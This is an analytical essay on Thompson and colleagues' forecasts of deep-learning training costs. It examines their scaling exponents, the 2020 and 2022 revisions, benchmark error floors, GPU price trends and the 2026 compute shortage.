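In July 2022, Thompson and colleagues published a substantially revised version. They had now examined more than 1,500 papers, and the main ImageNet regression covered 80 models. They replaced computation per pass with the total number of operations in training, including any preliminary training on other data. The slope was −0.082, listed in the regression table as an exponent of 12.1, with an interval of 10.6 to 14.1. The text rounds the slope to −0.08 and gives an exponent of 12.5. With an exponent of 12.1, halving the error takes about 4,400 times the compute.

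This version is harder to dismiss because compute explained 71% of the variance, so the direction of the regression matters less. Regressing compute on error would give an exponent of 0.71/0.082, or about 8.7, so halving the error would still take about 400 times the compute.

The revision also answered the scaling studies, arguing that a controlled experiment covers only the kinds of model the experimenters chose to train, whereas a survey of published models also captures better designs by other researchers. The field as a whole should therefore improve faster per unit of compute than any one family of models. In the data, however, some families appeared to do better than the field. The published NASNet models, for example, had an exponent of 5.3.

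Thompson and colleagues explained this by distinguishing between scaling up and scaling down. If removing a single operation from its training made a leading model useless, a graph would show spectacular scaling, because a tiny amount of compute would greatly improve performance. But the graph couldn't be used to predict what more compute would achieve. They suspected that the smaller NASNet models were poor for their size. Extending the NASNet trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models would give an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the actual record. The EfficientNet models, which were close to the best at nearly every size, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

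This is a good reason to distrust the NASNet figure, but a weaker reason to distrust the experiments Gwern had in mind. Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model at every scale, so their small models were not just untuned, scaled-down versions of a large one. Rosenfeld and colleagues did scale up, and their predictions held.

ImageNet models may also have scaled so badly because their set of training images was fixed. Under the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, if a developer enlarges the model but not the dataset, the error levels off at a value that depends on the data. Some leading systems added images from elsewhere, but many researchers used more and more compute on the same photographs. Hestness and colleagues increased the model and the dataset together and got an exponent of about 5. Part of the difference between 5 and 12 may therefore come from competing on a fixed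 dataset, and that part would not apply to developers who can collect more data.

### How far the curves hold

The two versions of the paper allow a rough test of how stable its exponents are. Both estimated them from hardware burden.

| Benchmark | 2020: models | 2020: exponent | 2022: models | 2022: exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13 | about 14 | 104 | 10.8 |
| MS COCO | 33 | about 50 | 20 | 16.0 |
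| SQuAD 1.1 | 16 | 7.7 | 12 | 10.5 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 13 | about 50 | 12 | 37.2 |
| WMT 2014, English–French | 13 | about 50 | 14 | no reliable estimate |

For MS COCO, the estimated increase in compute needed to halve the error fell from a factor of about a million billion to a factor of 65,000. The CoNLL estimate has an interval of 20 to 200. The larger ImageNet sample is also less reliable than it looks, because only 36 of the models had reported hardware data. Thompson and colleagues estimated the rest with a conversion formula based on the 11 models for which they had both measures, and they applied the same formula to some of the MS COCO models. The exponents are still large, but extrapolations of the 2020 curves far beyond the data would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude, according to Thompson and colleagues' figures two years later.

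Scaling laws from controlled experiments have lasted better, although they have limits too. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten as it neared the irreducible error, but they had reached this point only in toy problems, not in any real application. When their largest language models began to fall short of the trend, larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A bend in the curve can therefore mean that the model is poorly tuned rather than that scaling has stopped working.

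In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-examined the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues. They found that its published numbers did not fit the data well and that the margins of error were implausibly narrow. In their own fit, the compute exponent is about 5.6 instead of 6.5, a modest correction compared with the changes in the table above.

GPT-4 was a much harder test of a scaling law. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Scores on particular tasks were less predictable. One task was to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, and a curve fitted to their scores would have predicted further decline, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

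## Turning the curve into dollar forecasts

To convert their curves into costs, Thompson and colleagues picked a target error rate, read the corresponding compute off the curve, and multiplied it by the price of renting the hardware, which they took from an earlier study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their figures imply a price of about $1 per 10¹⁷ operations, which they applied to computations of every size.

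### The 2020 projections

They made each forecast twice, once with the power curve (the one with a compute exponent) and once with an exponential curve, and gave the results only as powers of ten. These are the main ones:

| Benchmark | Best error in 2020 and its cost | Target error | Cost on the power curve | Cost on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 11.5%, $10⁶ | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
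| | | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions) | 4.6%, $10⁵ | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ |
| | | 1% | $10¹⁰ | $10³² |
| MS COCO (finding objects) | 46.7%, $10⁶ to $10⁷ | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names) | 6.5%, $10⁵ | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10⁷⁴ |
| WMT 2014 (English–French) | 54.4%, $10⁴ | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |

The best-known forecast is $100 billion ($10¹¹) for an ImageNet error of 5%. The 1% target would cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times what the world produces in a year. But on the power curve, an error of 2% on SQuAD would have cost around $10 million, which a large company could have paid in 2020.

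The exponential forecasts are so much higher because that curve multiplies compute by a constant factor for each additional unit of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. According to the published coefficients for ImageNet, that factor is about 14. Performance is 8.7 at an error rate of 11.5%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. Going from 5% to 1% therefore adds 80 units and multiplies compute by 14⁸⁰, or about 10⁹². On the power curve, the same step multiplies compute by 10⁹.

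Thompson and colleagues reported both forecasts because the two curves fitted the data about equally well. For ImageNet, the power curve explained 45% of the variance and the exponential curve 48%, although these percentages are not strictly comparable because the curves predict different quantities. The data were therefore not enough to tell whether a 1% error would cost $10²⁰ or $10¹¹². Still, if either curve is roughly right, nobody would reach that target by adding compute alone.

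### The forecast for 2025

In their 2021 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Thompson and colleagues added a date to their forecast. They plotted the best ImageNet error rate against time and found that, if the gains of recent years continued, it would fall to 5% by 2025. They also plotted error against compute and found that a model with this error rate would need 10²⁸ operations, at a cost of $100 billion.

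Going from 10²³ operations in 2020 to 10²⁸ in 2025 requires tenfold growth every year. Amodei and Hernandez had found this rate for 2012 to 2017, so the forecast in effect assumed that compute for image classifiers would keep growing at the same rate. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Even if compute for an ImageNet classifier had also grown fivefold a year, the curve behind the $100 billion figure would have predicted an error of about 6.5% in 2025.

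Gabriel Manso, one of the four authors, later revised the date. In a talk reported by Gill (2024) in *CCC @ AAAS*, he expected an error of 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029 if the trend continued. He said the main limit was the ability to build more powerful computers, not the time needed to develop new models.

Neil Thompson, the paper's lead author, made a much more modest forecast in a 2020 interview with Synced. If the field stayed on its path, he said, the cost of training a system would rise from millions or tens of millions of dollars to "hundreds of millions or billions". Developers have since paid more than $100 million for single training runs, so at least the lower end of his forecast has held up. Progress can continue at such costs, since a company can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a model that earns more than that.

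### How much depends on the exponent

The 2021 article gives the ninth power as the relation between performance and compute and, a few paragraphs later, the $100 billion estimate. A reader would naturally assume that the second follows from the first, but it does not. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% improves performance by a factor of 2.3. With an exponent of 9, this takes

2.3⁹ ≈ 1,800 times the compute

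and turns $1 million into $1.8 billion. The forecast of $100 billion requires a factor of 100,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 14 (2.3¹⁴ ≈ 116,000). That exponent comes from the regression on hardware burden, not from the regression on operations per pass that gave the ninth power.

Hardware burden was a reasonable measure to use, since training cost depends on the compute for the whole training run. But the 13 models in that regression are too few to determine the slope precisely. Thompson and colleagues report a slope of −0.07 with a standard error of 0.02. The table below shows how the forecast changes when the slope moves by one or two standard errors, starting from a cost of $1 million at an error rate of 11.5%.

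| Slope | Exponent | Compute needed to reach 5% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 9.1 | 1,900 times | $1.9 billion |
| −0.09 | 11.1 | 10,000 times | $10 billion |
| −0.07 | 14.3 | 150,000 times | $150 billion |
| −0.05 | 20 | 17 million times | $17 trillion |
| −0.03 | 33.3 | 1.1 trillion times | $1.1 quintillion |

The range from the first row to the last is roughly a 95% interval, though slightly too narrow for such a small sample. It runs from an amount a large technology company could pay to about 10,000 times the world's annual output. The starting cost adds a little more uncertainty because it is rounded to a power of ten, so it could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

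The forecasts in all of these rows also depend on which variable is regressed on the other. Regressing compute on error for the same 13 models would give an exponent of 0.45 ÷ 0.07, or about 6.4, and a cost of around $200 million. The controlled ImageNet experiments of Hestness and colleagues imply an exponent of 5, which would give a cost of about $64 million. The choice of method alone changes the forecast by a factor of several hundred, though the lower exponents are not necessarily better estimates.

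In the article, Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that the predictions "aren't precise" but argued that, with such large numbers, they did not need to be. This is true of the 1% target, which would cost about $3.5 quadrillion, or more than 30 years of world output, even with an exponent of 9. The argument fails for the 5% target, because whether someone could afford it depends on the uncertain part of the calculation.

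### What changed by 2022

The 2022 revision repeated the projections with more data, a new starting point for each benchmark and almost the same price per operation. On the power curve, the forecasts changed as follows:

| Target error | Cost forecast in 2020 | Cost forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO, 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
| MS COCO, 10% | $10³⁶ | $10¹⁴ |
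| SQuAD 1.1, 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹² |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² |

The forecast had fallen from $100 billion to $1 billion within two years, and less than a year after the magazine article. Thompson and colleagues now estimated that reaching 5% error would take 567 times the compute of the best existing model, down from 100,000 times. Two changes contributed about equally. The exponent fell from about 14 to 10.8, which reduces the factor from 116,000 to about 8,000. The lowest error achieved fell from 11.5% to 9%, which reduces the factor further, to under 600.

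The MS COCO forecast failed most clearly. Model error fell from 46.7% in the first version to 38.7% in the second. With the 2020 exponent of about 50 and a starting cost of $1 million, this improvement should have raised the cost to about $12 billion, but the revision puts it at around $100,000. Rounding in the published slope cannot explain the difference, since an exponent of 40 would still give almost $2 billion. Much of the 2020 curve's steepness evidently came from the models sampled, not from the difficulty of the task.

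The SQuAD forecast moved in the opposite direction, mainly because Thompson and colleagues changed the scoring rule. In 2020 they used the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. In 2022 they used exact match, which gives credit only when the two are identical. The best error was 4.6% by F1 and 9.4% by exact match, so a target of 2% was now much further away. The exponent also rose, from 7.7 to 10.5. As a result, the forecast cost of reaching a 2% error rose from $10 million to $1 trillion, although the task had not become harder or computing more expensive.

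The revision contained no forecast for translation because the published systems had used such similar amounts of compute that Thompson and colleagues could no longer estimate a reliable slope.

### Whether the targets were reachable at any price

On the power curve, predicted error approaches zero as a developer adds compute. But real benchmarks have a minimum error, the constant c in the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because they contain mistakes and questions with several good answers. No amount of compute can reach a target below c, so any finite cost forecast for that target, even $10²⁰, is too low.

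For ImageNet, the 5% target may already be below that floor. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use to compare models. A classifier that named every object correctly would therefore get an error of about 6%. A model can do better by learning the annotators' habits. If they regularly confused two breeds of dog, for instance, the training labels will contain the same confusion, and a model that reproduces it will score higher. But random mistakes can't be learned, and nobody would pay $100 billion for a model that reproduces the regular ones.

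A very low ImageNet error would also not guarantee an equally low error on other photographs. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by closely imitating the original procedure. The accuracy of existing models dropped by 11 to 14% on the new photographs. A model with an error of 5% on ImageNet could therefore make considerably more mistakes on photographs that look much the same to a person.

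On SQuAD, models had passed the human score before the forecast appeared. People get an F1 score of 91.2%, an error of 8.8%, while the best model in the 2020 projections had an error of 4.6%. The human score is this low because the answers are phrases from a Wikipedia passage, and people disagree about where a phrase should begin and end. A correct answer of "1969" loses points if the answer key has "in 1969". Exact match is stricter, and people score only 82.3% on it. Reaching 98% or 99% on either measure would mostly require guessing which words the annotators happened to select.

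The translation targets are the least realistic. The benchmark uses BLEU, which measures how many words and short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. A translation gets 100 only if it is identical to a reference. Thompson and colleagues defined the error as 100 minus the BLEU score, so errors of 30% and 10% correspond to scores of 70 and 90. They noted that even a human translator may not reach 100. "Tout de suite" and "immédiatement" are both good French for "immediately", but a system that uses the one missing from the reference loses points. A perfect translator could easily score below 70, and more compute would not raise that score.

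Similarly, an error of 10% on MS COCO would require models to draw boxes around objects that match the annotators' almost perfectly, probably more closely than a second annotator's would. The benchmark measures the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The final score averages over several thresholds, the strictest of which requires an overlap of 95%. For a small object, a difference of a pixel or two can mean failure.

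The targets thus combine two kinds of error. Some of the errors remaining in 2020 were real failures to recognise an object or understand a question, and more compute could reduce these. The rest came from faults in the answer key. The projections assume that both kinds cost the same to remove.

### Later results

By mid-2022, models had improved on all five benchmarks but had not reached any of the targets. The figures in this table come from the two versions of the paper and are scores rather than error rates.

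| Benchmark and measure | Best in 2020 | Best in 2022 | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 88.4 | 91.0 | 95 and 99 |
| MS COCO, average precision | 53.3 | 63.3 | 70 and 90 |
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | 89.9 | 90.6 | 98 and 99 |
| CoNLL 2003, F1 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 98 and 99 |
| WMT 2014 English–French, BLEU | 45.6 | 46.4 | 70 and 90 |

Gains were small on every benchmark except MS COCO. Small gains are consistent with very steep compute requirements, but they would also be expected if error rates were already close to the lowest achievable.

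Meta Pseudo Labels, a classifier from Google, set an ImageNet record with an error of 9.8%, compared with 11.6% for NoisyStudent. Thompson and colleagues report that it trained on 2,048 TPU cores for 11 days, which would cost about $540,000 at Google's public rate of $1 per core per hour. NoisyStudent had used about the same number of TPUs for six days, so Meta Pseudo Labels took less than twice the hardware time. An exponent of 14 would have implied more than ten times as much for that drop in error. The two systems used the same network design, and most of the gain came from a better training method.

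The ImageNet record in the 2022 revision is an error of 9%, set by CoCa, another Google model. In his 2024 talk, Manso still spoke of reaching 5% in the future. The missed date of 2025 is not evidence that costs had stopped progress, because developers were spending far less than the forecast sums on this target. The last annual ImageNet contest was held in 2017, and the leading developers increasingly competed on tests of language, mathematics and programming.

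Thompson and colleagues limited the revision to benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. This made the error rates easier to interpret, but it excluded models that generate language or audio, the kind on which companies were about to spend the most.

Some of these companies later used more compute than the revised ImageNet forecast required. Under that forecast, reaching an error of 5% would take 10²⁶ operations, and training the language model Grok 4 took about five times as many. The original forecast of 10²⁸ operations is still about 20 times larger than Grok 4's training run. Developers therefore had enough compute to try for the revised target, but they had little reason to, since a somewhat better ImageNet score would have been worth very little compared with a better general-purpose model.

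### What Thompson and colleagues expected to happen

Thompson and colleagues projected costs such as $100 billion for ImageNet to show how much efficiency would have to improve. For an ImageNet error of 5%, better hardware and algorithms together would have to improve it by a factor of 100,000. Directly below the projections in their 2020 paper, they wrote that they did not expect developers to use the compute implied by the targets, because the costs would be prohibitive and researchers were working hard on better methods.

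On this reading, the $100 billion measures how far existing methods were from the target. The forecast is not wrong just because nobody spent the money, or if someone reaches the target cheaply with better methods. The disclaimer was visible enough for VentureBeat to include it in its coverage. Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* presented the table as one of the paper's highlights and introduced it by saying that the computing power needed was "becoming prohibitive".

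But in the paragraph after the disclaimer, Thompson and colleagues wrote that on current trends "it will not be possible for deep learning to hit these benchmarks", and that only a fundamental redesign would help. In their conclusion, they called important milestones "impossible if current trajectories hold". These statements are compatible with the disclaimer only if the "current trajectory" excludes improvements in efficiency.

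The paper's own regression shows that those improvements were already part of the trajectory. When Thompson and colleagues added a yearly trend to the ImageNet data, they found that the error fell by about 9% a year at constant compute. At this rate, it would fall from 11.5% to 5% in nine years, by 2029, with a margin of error of roughly 6 to 18 years. They also warned that better algorithms might help models behind the frontier more than the best ones, and that finding such algorithms might itself take more compute. Still, a trend that would reach the target in a decade or two is slow progress and shouldn't be called "impossible".

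In the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues made the condition explicit in one place by replacing "along current trends" with "without substantial efficiency improvements". The conclusion still called the milestones impossible on current trajectories. According to Gill, Manso stated the condition more clearly in his 2024 talk, saying that the line assumed nobody would do anything to prevent the outcome and that researchers were in fact trying many things.

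Researchers outside the group were divided about the magazine article. In a discussion published by AIhub (2021), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called it "very misleading". He thought it claimed that nobody used specialised chips such as TPUs, and objected that Google did all its computation on them. He had misread the article, which said this about entirely different kinds of hardware, such as optical and quantum computers. Dietterich agreed with its main point that adding compute brought diminishing returns. He expected a better theory of deep learning to remove much of the waste, and said he would be amazed if developers were still spending "this kind of money" in ten years.

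Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University, who took part in the same discussion, considered the article premature. He said the field was not even 10% of the way through what was going to happen, and that costs would fall as researchers learned to make networks smaller. Hanson was right that no collapse was near. But he, Dietterich, and Thompson and colleagues all expected relief to come from lower costs, and none of them suggested that developers might pay far more because the models had become more valuable.

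Thompson and colleagues also left out this possibility when they wrote that the field could either raise performance without more computing power or "have performance stagnate". In the magazine article, they allowed that researchers might give up on problems that had become too expensive, and expected progress to "languish" if they did. Most leading developers did move on from ImageNet, but they put their compute into language models, where progress continued.

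## The price of computation and the expected end of Moore's law

The $100 billion estimate for ImageNet was based on 2020 hardware prices, so it falls whenever a dollar buys more operations. Computation had been getting rapidly cheaper for decades, but by 2020 many computer scientists thought this trend was ending.

### Why smaller transistors made computation cheaper

Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Manufacturers print chips on discs of silicon called wafers. If a wafer costs about the same to process however small the transistors are, halving the area of each transistor roughly halves its cost.

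Smaller transistors also used less power. The power a transistor draws is roughly

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the amount of charge it stores per volt, and frequency is how often it switches. Shrinking a transistor to 70% of its width reduced the capacitance and the voltage to about 70%, and let it switch 1/0.7 times as often. The power per transistor then became 0.7 × 0.7² ÷ 0.7, or 49% of what it was. Since about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, the chip drew the same power as before while doing nearly three times the work. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard.

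In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), John Hennessy and David Patterson, who won the Turing Award for their work on processor design, described how both trends faded. Dennard scaling slowed significantly from 2007 and was almost gone by 2012. From then on, more transistors meant more heat, and chips sometimes had to slow down or switch off parts of themselves. Moore's law began to slow around 2000, and by 2018 chips fell short of its prediction by a factor of about 15. General-purpose processors became about 50% faster each year between 1986 and 2002, but were gaining only 3% a year when the paper was published. Hennessy (2020) added in a talk that the cost per transistor was no longer falling as fast either.

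Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, looked for gains in software, algorithms and chip design instead. They expected these gains to be substantial but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. In one of their examples, which Hennessy and Patterson repeat, a program that multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) ran more than 62,000 times faster after programmers rewrote it to make full use of the processor. Most machine-learning software already used optimised routines for matrix multiplication, so it had much less to gain.

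In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued that sales of general-purpose processors had always paid for the next generation. When large users move to specialised chips, less money is left for improving the general ones, which drives more users away. On this account, the end of Moore's law would be worst for users whose work was too unusual to justify its own chip, and deep learning was clearly not in that position.

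Some of the people who announced the end of Moore's law were very optimistic about AI. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, Patterson predicted that chips and supercomputers designed for machine learning would improve even faster than the yearly doubling Moore predicted in 1965.

### How the forecasts treated hardware

Compute rose more than 1,000-fold from AlexNet to NASNet-A six years later, but better hardware accounted for only a factor of six, according to the 2021 article by Thompson and colleagues. The remaining factor of about 170 came from using more chips and running them for longer.

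In their 2020 paper, Thompson and colleagues explained that this was a change from earlier decades, when neural networks grew only about as fast as hardware improved, so the cost of running them stayed roughly the same. The move from ordinary processors to GPUs then brought a speed-up of more than 35-fold by 2012, but the field could make that move only once. They expected diminishing returns from further specialisation, and noted that more exotic hardware, such as optical chips, had not yet displaced GPUs and TPUs.

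Using 2020 prices became harder to justify once the 2021 article gave 2025 as the date for the $100 billion cost. A sixfold gain in six years is about 35% a year, and five more years at that rate would have reduced the cost to around $22 billion.

### What improved in AI chips

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. A general-purpose processor is inefficient at this because much of its energy goes into moving numbers around and handling instructions. Hennessy and Patterson cite an estimate that reading from a small memory on the chip takes about 200 times as much energy as adding two whole numbers. Matrix units save much of this energy by loading each number once and using it in many multiplications.

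Google's first TPU, in use since 2015, had a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers and could carry out 65,536 multiply-and-add steps in every clock cycle. It ran Google's trained networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and was more than 80 times as energy-efficient. It could not train networks, but later TPUs could. Nvidia added matrix units called Tensor Cores to its GPUs in 2017. Each first-generation core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

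Chips also began to use less precise numbers. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number, but neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, and 16 bits are often enough to train them. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to its data-centre GPUs in 2016 and for 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. This source of progress will run out, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

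Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe two further changes:

- **Faster memory.** In 2016 Nvidia began to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the processor. The first GPU with it could read 732 gigabytes per second, compared with 333 for the best of the previous generation.
- **Larger chips.** Printing equipment limits the size of a single piece of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, introduced in 2024, get around this by joining two pieces with a very fast link, so that they work as one processor.

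Faster connections between GPUs also help, because a large training run has to exchange data among thousands of them.

Some of these gains left other users worse off. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company prioritized the short numbers that AI uses. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

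### Gains per chip, per dollar and per watt

A chip that is twice as fast lowers the price of computation only if it costs less than twice as much. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who include Neil Thompson, collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The table gives average annual growth, with speed measured in 16-bit arithmetic. The approximate figures are calculated from the other rows.

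| | All data-centre GPUs | Best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 62% | 69% |
| Speed per dollar | 41% | about 38% |
| Speed per watt | about 55% | 55% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |

Speed per chip doubled about every 1.4 years, which is faster than Moore's law in its usual form but slower than the annual doubling that Patterson had expected AI chips to beat. Buyers paid for part of this gain through higher launch prices. Speed per dollar matters most for the forecasts, and it grew 41% a year, doubling every two years. That is the pace of Moore's law, which was failing for transistors at the time.

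These figures somewhat overstate the progress, because they are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. They also include the one-off gain from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, without which speed per dollar grew by 31% a year. Memory improved much more slowly, with bandwidth per dollar rising by 8% a year and capacity per dollar by 9%. When arithmetic speeds up faster than memory, processors spend more of their time waiting for data.

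Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of the chips buyers chose, weighting each chip by how much they spent on it and adjusting for inflation. It grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It barely changed until mid-2024, while most of the spending went on Nvidia's H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, which is closer to 40% a year. The fitted rate of 49% is higher because most of the rise came within a short period.

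Computing power per dollar also grew 49% a year over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much.

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers, so the result stays the same when a chip doubles its speed by halving that length. A developer who can train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers may therefore gain up to another factor of two.

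The price of a chip also includes the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is largely because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A company that designs its own chips can therefore lower its computing costs without any advance in chip technology.

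### The $100 billion training run at 2026 prices

Thompson's research group at MIT has since published a newer price than the 10¹⁷ operations per dollar behind the 2020 projections. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes that an H100 rents for $1.50 an hour, has a peak speed of 990 × 10¹² operations per second, and does useful work 40% of the time:

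990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $1.50 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar

At this price, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $105 million. The run of 10²⁸ operations that Thompson and colleagues priced at $100 billion would cost about $10.5 billion.

The comparison is rough because hardware burden ignores idle chips. If the 2026 estimate ignored them too, it would be only $4.2 billion. But $1.50 an hour is a low rent for 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At $2.74 an hour and 40% useful work, the run would cost $19 billion. A tenfold fall since 2020 is therefore a fair central estimate, but it could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

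Thompson and colleagues had called for a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, and hardware supplied about a factor of ten in six years. Even at 49% a year, hardware alone would take 29 years to supply the whole gain. They were right that cheaper chips alone would not be enough, but leaving them out made the forecast cost of a run in 2026 about ten times too high.

### Did the price of computation stop falling?

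MIT FutureTech also estimated what the same 10²⁶ operations would have cost in earlier periods, in 2026 dollars:

| Year | Machine | Assumptions | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | 500 operations per second, nonstop for 9 years | $9 × 10²¹ |
| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | $97 million, used for 7 years, 25% useful work | $12 billion |
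| 2026 | Rented H100s | $1.50 an hour, 40% useful work | $105 million |

The first two costs include electricity. In 1946 the cost would have been about 70 million times today's world output. Between 2012 and 2026 it fell 114-fold, which MIT FutureTech calls a "mere" reduction and evidence of minimal efficiency gains.

That description is too harsh, because the first period lasted 66 years and the second only 14, so the total falls are not comparable. From 1946 to 2012, the cost fell about 719 billion-fold. (MIT FutureTech writes "719 trillion", but its own dollar figures give billions.) A dollar therefore bought about 51% more computation each year, compared with 40% from 2012 to 2026. Doubling every two years for 14 years gives a factor of 128, so the 114-fold fall since 2012 is close to what Moore's law would predict. Had the earlier rate of 51% continued, the cost would have fallen about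 330-fold, and the training run would now cost a third as much.

The exact rate depends on debatable assumptions. MIT FutureTech assumed that Titan spent 25% of its capacity on useful work, because two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, judged that share historically reasonable. If the share were 40%, as assumed for the H100, the price would have fallen 71-fold, or 36% a year. Titan's builders quoted its speed for 64-bit arithmetic, while the H100's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, so part of the gain comes from lower precision. However, the comparison also understates the fall, because the rent for an H100 covers the owner's profit and the data centre, while the figure for Titan covers only the machine and its electricity.

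Improvement in general-purpose processors slowed as expected, to 3% a year. The price of computation for AI also fell somewhat more slowly than before, but much faster than that 3% would suggest. The forecasters were still right that cheaper hardware would offset only a small part of the growth in compute.

### The shortage of 2026

The price of renting a given chip rose in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks what customers pay for an H100 on a one-year contract. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a typical range of $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, falling to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. By March 2026 the range had risen to $2.00–2.70. Rentals without a contract had sold out in February.

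Most people in the industry had expected rents for a four-year-old chip to keep falling as better ones arrived, as they normally would. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the reversal to a surge in demand, especially from AI agents that write software, and to a shortage of parts. Contract prices for two common types of computer memory were on track to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the added memory cost, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled orders, which left even fewer chips to rent. Factory capacity for the most advanced processors was also tight. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange some rentals, so it has an interest in an active market, but the October prices in EconoTimes confirm that rents stayed high.

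The shortage then began to affect the price of new machines. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had told large customers to expect memory costs to raise the price of servers shipping in early 2027 by more than 15%. Tunguz (2026), in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, noted in August that the price of the HBM in current AI chips had risen by 20% and that forecasters expected the price of the next version to double. Short-term rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, had stayed flat until then. Memory had already improved more slowly per dollar than any other part of a GPU.

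Epoch AI's price data end in 2025 and do not include these price increases. At its rate of 49% a year, a price increase of 15% cancels about four months of progress. The rise in H100 rents from $1.70 to $2.35, the midpoints of the ranges for October and March, cancels about ten months. The forecasters expected computation to stop getting cheaper because engineers would run out of ways to improve chips, but it became more expensive in 2026 because customers wanted more chips than the industry could make. Large AI developers had some protection, since they often book capacity for four or five years at a time, but SemiAnalysis found that they were competing for shorter contracts as well.

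## Algorithmic efficiency

Thompson and colleagues said that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would require a 100,000-fold gain. By 2026, cheaper hardware had supplied a factor of about ten, and the rest would have to come from better methods. The cost projections assumed that methods would not improve, although two groups, including Thompson's own, had already estimated how fast they were improving.

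### How to measure better methods

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when training a model to the same level of performance takes half the compute. The gain can come from a better network design, training procedure or balance between model size and data. Most studies also count better training data, because they cannot separate its effect from the others.

Researchers estimate the gain in two main ways. They can train an old model and a new one to the same score and compare the number of operations each needed. This measures the gain directly, but only for that score. Alternatively, they can collect many published results and fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date, then use it to estimate how much extra compute would improve performance as much as a year of algorithmic progress.

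The fitted trend is a residual, meaning that it contains every improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output left over after they have counted labour and capital. The usual model is

capability = quality of algorithms × training compute

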